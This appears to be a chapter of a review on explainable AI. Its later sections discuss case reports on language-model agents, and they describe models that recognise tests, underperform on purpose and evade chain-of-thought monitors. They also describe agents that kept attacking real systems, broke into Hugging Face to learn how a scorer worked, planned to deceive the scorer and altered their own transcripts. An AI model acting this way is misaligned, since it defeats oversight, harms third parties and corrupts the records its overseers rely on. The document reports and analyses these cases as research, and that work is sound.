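Kenny and colleagues left the biography task out of their main results because the language models standing in for people were so accurate without help that explanations had little room to improve their answers. When models don't need explanations to do a task, their results are poor evidence of whether people would need them.

The other failure was in improving the diabetes model, where each language model had five attempts to choose better training data. Kenny and colleagues used another language model to examine 420 of the fourth attempts. Only 40 beat the previous best, and 314 did worse. In 88 cases, the model making the attempt contradicted numbers or rules it had been given. The test was also too coarse, since 19 of the 40 improvements came from classifying one more patient correctly out of 116. Newer models were not reliably better. Claude 4.8 Opus had a correlation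 of −0.50 with the human ranking, while the much older GPT-4o mini matched it exactly.

The adapted tasks also differed from the originals. Kenny and colleagues invented a rule with unnamed inputs so that the models couldn't use the blood alcohol formula they had probably seen in training. The models learned the rule from five examples, whereas people had practised on 40 cases. Agreement on such different tasks suggests that some effects are fairly robust, but it doesn't show that the models respond to explanations for the same reasons as people. Kenny and colleagues recommend using the models to supplement human studies. That seems right for choosing which of ten explanations to test on people first, if their effects are likely to differ a lot.

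### The same explanations under two purposes

Combined dashboards did best for improving a model, counterfactuals for learning and examples for reliance. These different results may not be due to purpose, because the experiments also used different people, systems and tasks, and mostly different explanations. For example, nobody in the drink-drive experiment saw similar past cases, so we don't know how those would have ranked. To show that purpose changes the ranking, researchers have to test the same explanations under at least two purposes.

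A chess experiment comes close to measuring whether an explanation did its job. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online participants solve puzzles involving two tactics, forks and pins. When participants made a mistake during practice, an assistant recommended the right move. One group got no explanation, another got an empty one (for example, that the move was the most advantageous), and a third got an informative one (for example, that the move used a pawn to attack the king and rook at once). Everyone then solved test puzzles without help.

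The score for each puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds). Solving a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds gives 0.129, while taking 48 seconds for the same two moves gives 0.102.

| Explanation | Practice, with recommendations | Test, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The empty explanation had the highest average during practice and the lowest in the test. If practice represents getting help now and the test represents learning for later, the best explanation seems to depend on the purpose. People were about equally satisfied with all three conditions, so their ratings did not reflect these differences.

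The evidence for a reversal is weaker than the averages suggest. Informative explanations were significantly better than empty ones in the test, but the two did not differ significantly during practice, so they may have been equally good then, or the informative ones slightly better. Shymanski and colleagues also discarded 163 of 371 test attempts because people didn't finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. This removed careless participants, but probably also some who had learned nothing.

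Other experiments vary the task but don't settle whether the best explanation depends on its purpose. Buçinca and colleagues found that results on one task, predicting an AI's output, did not predict results on another. But people seldom want to predict an AI's output, and researchers usually use that task as a substitute for a real purpose. Warren and colleagues describe another experiment in which people received the same set of decision rules for two tasks. They predicted the system's output quickly and accurately, but did worse when asked whether a change to the input would alter the output. This shows that an explanation can suit one task better than another, but not that a different explanation would have worked better for the second task.

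A bank could run a more direct test by randomly giving refused applicants either a counterfactual or a list of the records that counted against them. Half of each group would look for mistakes in the bank's data, and the other half would plan a new application. The bank would then count the real errors the first half found and the loans the second half later received. To show that the better explanation depends on its purpose, the list would have to be clearly better for finding errors and the counterfactual clearly better for getting a loan. A larger gap for one purpose than for the other would not be enough, because errors and loans are measured in different units.

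## Case reports on large language models and agents

Researchers chose the purposes for the experiments on diabetes models, chess puzzles and blood alcohol. Developers of large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it, have instead had to explain whatever their models did. Many of their reports concern agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run commands and work on a task for hours or days. An agent can take thousands of actions, while the bank's model produces one score per applicant, so people may want a reason for the agent's whole sequence of actions.

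### Auditing a model before release

A model may pick up aims in training that nobody intended and that its answers don't reveal. In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked whether the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to serious harm later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which covers GPT-6 Astra, describes an earlier check that must take place before OpenAI uses such a model internally.

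Behavioural tests can't establish how a model normally behaves if it acts differently when it recognises a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than its predecessors at recognising tests, and Mythos Preview seems to recognise them more often than Opus 4.6, another earlier model. If a model passes all 1,000 of an auditor's tests, its failure rate on such tasks is probably below 0.3%. But if it recognised 900 of the tests, only the other 100 show how it normally behaves, and the limit rises to 3%. This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's safety scenario, with the added difficulty that the test can change the result.

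Auditors therefore also look inside the model. Anthropic did this for Sonnet 4.5 using activation steering. In this technique, researchers find a pattern in the network's internal activity that accompanies some property, such as treating a situation as a test, then weaken or strengthen it while the model runs and observe what changes. If weakening the test-recognition pattern makes the model behave worse, its good test results depended partly on recognising the tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites this audit as a case where a simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

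According to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Anthropic's tools detected internal features related to concealment and manipulation while Mythos Preview was breaking rules. In one training episode, the model's internal activity pointed to a plan to hide its actions from the program that graded it, but its written notes didn't mention the plan.

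Such a feature is a reason for suspicion, but its name is the researchers' interpretation. A feature they call "concealment" might also be active when a model writes a harmless story about a burglar. Finding no worrying features wouldn't rule out a problem either, since the tools may miss some. Anthropic based its answer on both internal evidence and the model's behaviour. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far, but added that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. IST notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions.

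### When written reasoning counts as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a ready-made explanation. In one respect it is better than a post-hoc explanation, because the model writes it before the answer and uses it as input for everything that follows. On a long problem, the model may need it to reach the answer.

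But the network also does a great deal of computation for each word that doesn't appear in the text. Suppose a bank has a language model assess 200 loan applications, then changes only the surnames and runs them again. The decision changes in 12 cases, and the reasoning never mentions a surname. The reasoning about debt may be true, but it leaves out something that affected those 12 decisions. The bank can also edit the reasoning, for example replacing a high debt ratio with a low one, and let the model continue from there. If the model still refuses the loan, that part of the text probably had little effect on the decision.

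Monitoring a model takes less than a full explanation, because one incriminating sentence is enough to raise an alarm. OpenAI runs automated monitors that read its agents' actions and reasoning. In September 2026 it reported that Astra's "monitorability" was lower than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without the monitors detecting it, and it could sometimes evade them when told to carry out sabotage. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that OpenAI researchers had co-signed a paper in mid-2025 calling such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

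OpenAI gives two reasons not to overstate the problem. The findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. The risk may therefore be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because a model that has to plan at length still has to write its plan down.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags depend partly on written reasoning, some of the drop may reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitors catch 80 cases, while Astra misbehaves 80 times and they catch 40. Flags would halve, although misbehaviour had fallen by only a fifth. OpenAI concludes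 that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Finding the cause of a known fault

In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It then investigated why they acted as they did.

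The configuration mistake explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why they carried on. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reports that Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was probably real. An internal research model also broke into a company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic named two further causes: motivated reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that the supposed simulation was real, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow goal.

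Users can learn from these labels what to watch for. An engineer repairing the model also needs to know what in its training encouraged the behaviour, which is the depth of explanation that Sheh and Monteath thought a repair requires. If she suspects that training rewarded task completion too heavily, she can train another version with a different reward and see whether it stops sooner. An explanation is satisfactory for her if it leads to a change that removes the fault.

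Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR gets an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from staff.

### Investigating the Hugging Face incident

METR had already investigated a larger incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. IEEE P7001 had already listed accident investigators as a separate audience. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI, which asked for the last one:

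| Question | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What were their instructions? | The original task, which allowed only one way of solving it |
| What happened, in what order? | A timeline built from messages and transcripts |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | Quotations, and counts of the reasons they wrote down |
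| Did they conceal their actions? | Examples, and a search of all the transcripts |
| Did they work together? | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files |
| Did the test itself contribute? | An account of the conditions that encouraged cheating |

Together, these answers resemble an accident report, in which the explanation is the sequence of events and what each participant believed at the time. None of the answers is a feature attribution.

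Beliefs turned out to be important. The agents had found a way to produce the answers that the test asked for, so it is puzzling that they went on to attack another company. METR found that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Many of the agents also had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, a problem that the test's designers estimate affects 30–40% of the targets. So the main reason for the attack seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked, and stealing solutions mattered less. METR had software classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time:

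| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons. The software assigned each agent a main reason, which was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30, but METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

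The agents' written reasoning also helps show whether they misunderstood the rules or knowingly broke them. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that concluded it was allowed. Clearer rules alone would therefore probably not have prevented the attack. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

This evidence is stronger for what the agents wrote than for what they left out. METR found many plans to deceive the automated scorer but only a few weak signs that the agents hid things from people. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, which is a reason to think they wrote fairly openly about deceiving it. If a model leaves out incriminating thoughts, as Astra more often does, finding no mention of deceiving people in its reasoning would be much less reassuring.

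METR couldn't test how the main model would have behaved with solvable tasks or accurate information about the scorer, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR also didn't study the agents that never joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts came from those that used the shared message board. If, for example, 7,000 of 20,000 agents had impossible tasks and 1,000 of them joined in, compared with 200 of the other 13,000, the rates would be 14% and 1.5%. That would be good evidence that impossible tasks mattered. METR instead based its account of the test's influence on the agents' reasoning and the order of events.

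METR's investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to do much of the reading, because most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often millions of words or word fragments. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's misleading description of its own work was deceptive. At least 96 transcripts also contained false records, because agents had been experimenting with ways to alter the transcripts. All the alterations METR found were small and obvious.

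METR calls its answers preliminary. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The investigation gave the public a credible account of what happened and what the agents were trying to do, but engineers would also need to know how the behaviour arose in training to prevent another incident.

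### Learning about the world, and the purposes researchers state

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), written with contributors from more than a dozen organisations, lists practical and scientific goals for understanding neural networks. These include monitoring and auditing models, controlling and predicting their behaviour, and improving how developers train them.

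Researchers also hope to learn things from models that people don't already know, an idea known as "microscope AI". One of the clearest attempts used the game-playing program AlphaZero rather than a language model. Researchers extracted ideas from it that they thought were new to human players, and showed four chess grandmasters positions that illustrated them. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters did better on further positions of the same kind. With only four players, practice may account for some of the improvement. A scientist or chess player needs an idea they can use without the model and check independently of it.

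Nanda, who contributed to the list, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has since narrowed its aims. Introducing an interview with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His team now starts from a concrete safety problem, chooses a measurable proxy task, and judges methods by how well they perform on it. He considers the steering of Sonnet 4.5 a prime example of this approach. If an auditor can answer a question with a simple technique, a more elaborate one is worth using only if it works better.

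This is close to Hullman's view that an explanation is worth what it adds to a decision. It has a familiar weakness, since Buçinca and colleagues found that results on a substitute task didn't predict results on the real one. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of direction but warns that the more researchers optimise for a substitute, the further it may drift from the goal. For instance, a team could get very good at detecting hidden aims that colleagues planted in test models and still miss aims that arise by accident.

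*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more broadly that a field can't pursue both understanding and a score, because the score ends up taking priority. Its example is a method that translates a network's internal activity into words. The translation may help on a task, but nobody can trace which part of the activity produced it, and it can contain fabrications. Lipton had the same worry about a system in which one model explained another's game strategy.

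A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team's position essay, defends understanding as an aim in itself. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all before they had the theories. These examples benefit from hindsight, since people remember the curiosity that proved useful. But a test of usefulness can only cover questions that somebody has already asked. Caruana and colleagues weren't looking for badly coded heart rates when they read the graphs of their pneumonia model. The DeepMind approach seems the better way to choose tools for an audit with a known question, but a poor way to decide whether to look for unknown ones.

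### Which purposes are new

The next table compares these purposes with the lists from before 2022.

| Purpose | Closest purpose on the older lists | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a model for unstated aims | Checking compliance, finding faults | The model may recognise the test |
| Find the cause of a known fault | Debugging | The fault can be a course of action lasting days |
| Learn about the world | Education, causality, learning about a domain | Very little |
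| Investigate an incident | None in the five reviews | Investigators ask what many agents believed and how they cooperated |
| Monitor a model at work | Judging whether a prediction is reliable | Another program reads the explanation first |
| Control a model through its internal activity | Improving the model | Researchers can change behaviour without retraining |
| Understand models for their own sake | Scientific understanding | The model is the object of study |

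The clearest new reason to explain decisions is to detect concealment by the model itself. Earlier writers worried that an explanation method might misrepresent a model, or that a company might mislead its customers. The pneumonia model could be wrong about asthma, but nobody had to check whether it behaved differently during an evaluation.

The other novelty is that software processes the explanations before people read them. Most earlier definitions assume that a person receives the explanation directly. OpenAI's monitors and METR's analysis software process far more reasoning than any person could read, and people see what the software selects. An explanation can therefore be clear to the person who finally reads it and still be wrong because the software made a mistake.

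### Who writes the reports

Developers decide which of these cases become public and how much outsiders see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But reviewers who see only a developer's report can find weak arguments in it more easily than facts it leaves out.

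OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report and limited it to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, but few researchers who conduct interview studies or experiments have to weigh such a risk.

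Case reports can't show how common any of these needs are, because they are published selectively. If internal tools help in 3 audits out of 50 and a developer writes up only those 3, readers will think the tools nearly always help. Incidents get reported when they are serious and somebody notices them, so the well-hidden aims that auditors worry about most are the least likely to appear in a report.

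Developers and investigators they had invited asked the questions in these reports. Even the company that OpenAI's agents attacked didn't set METR's questions, and METR's investigation didn't cover the extent of the security breach. Nobody in these reports is contesting a decision or trying to get a better one next time. If a bank used a language model to help refuse a loan, the applicant would still need to know about the missed payment that led to the refusal.
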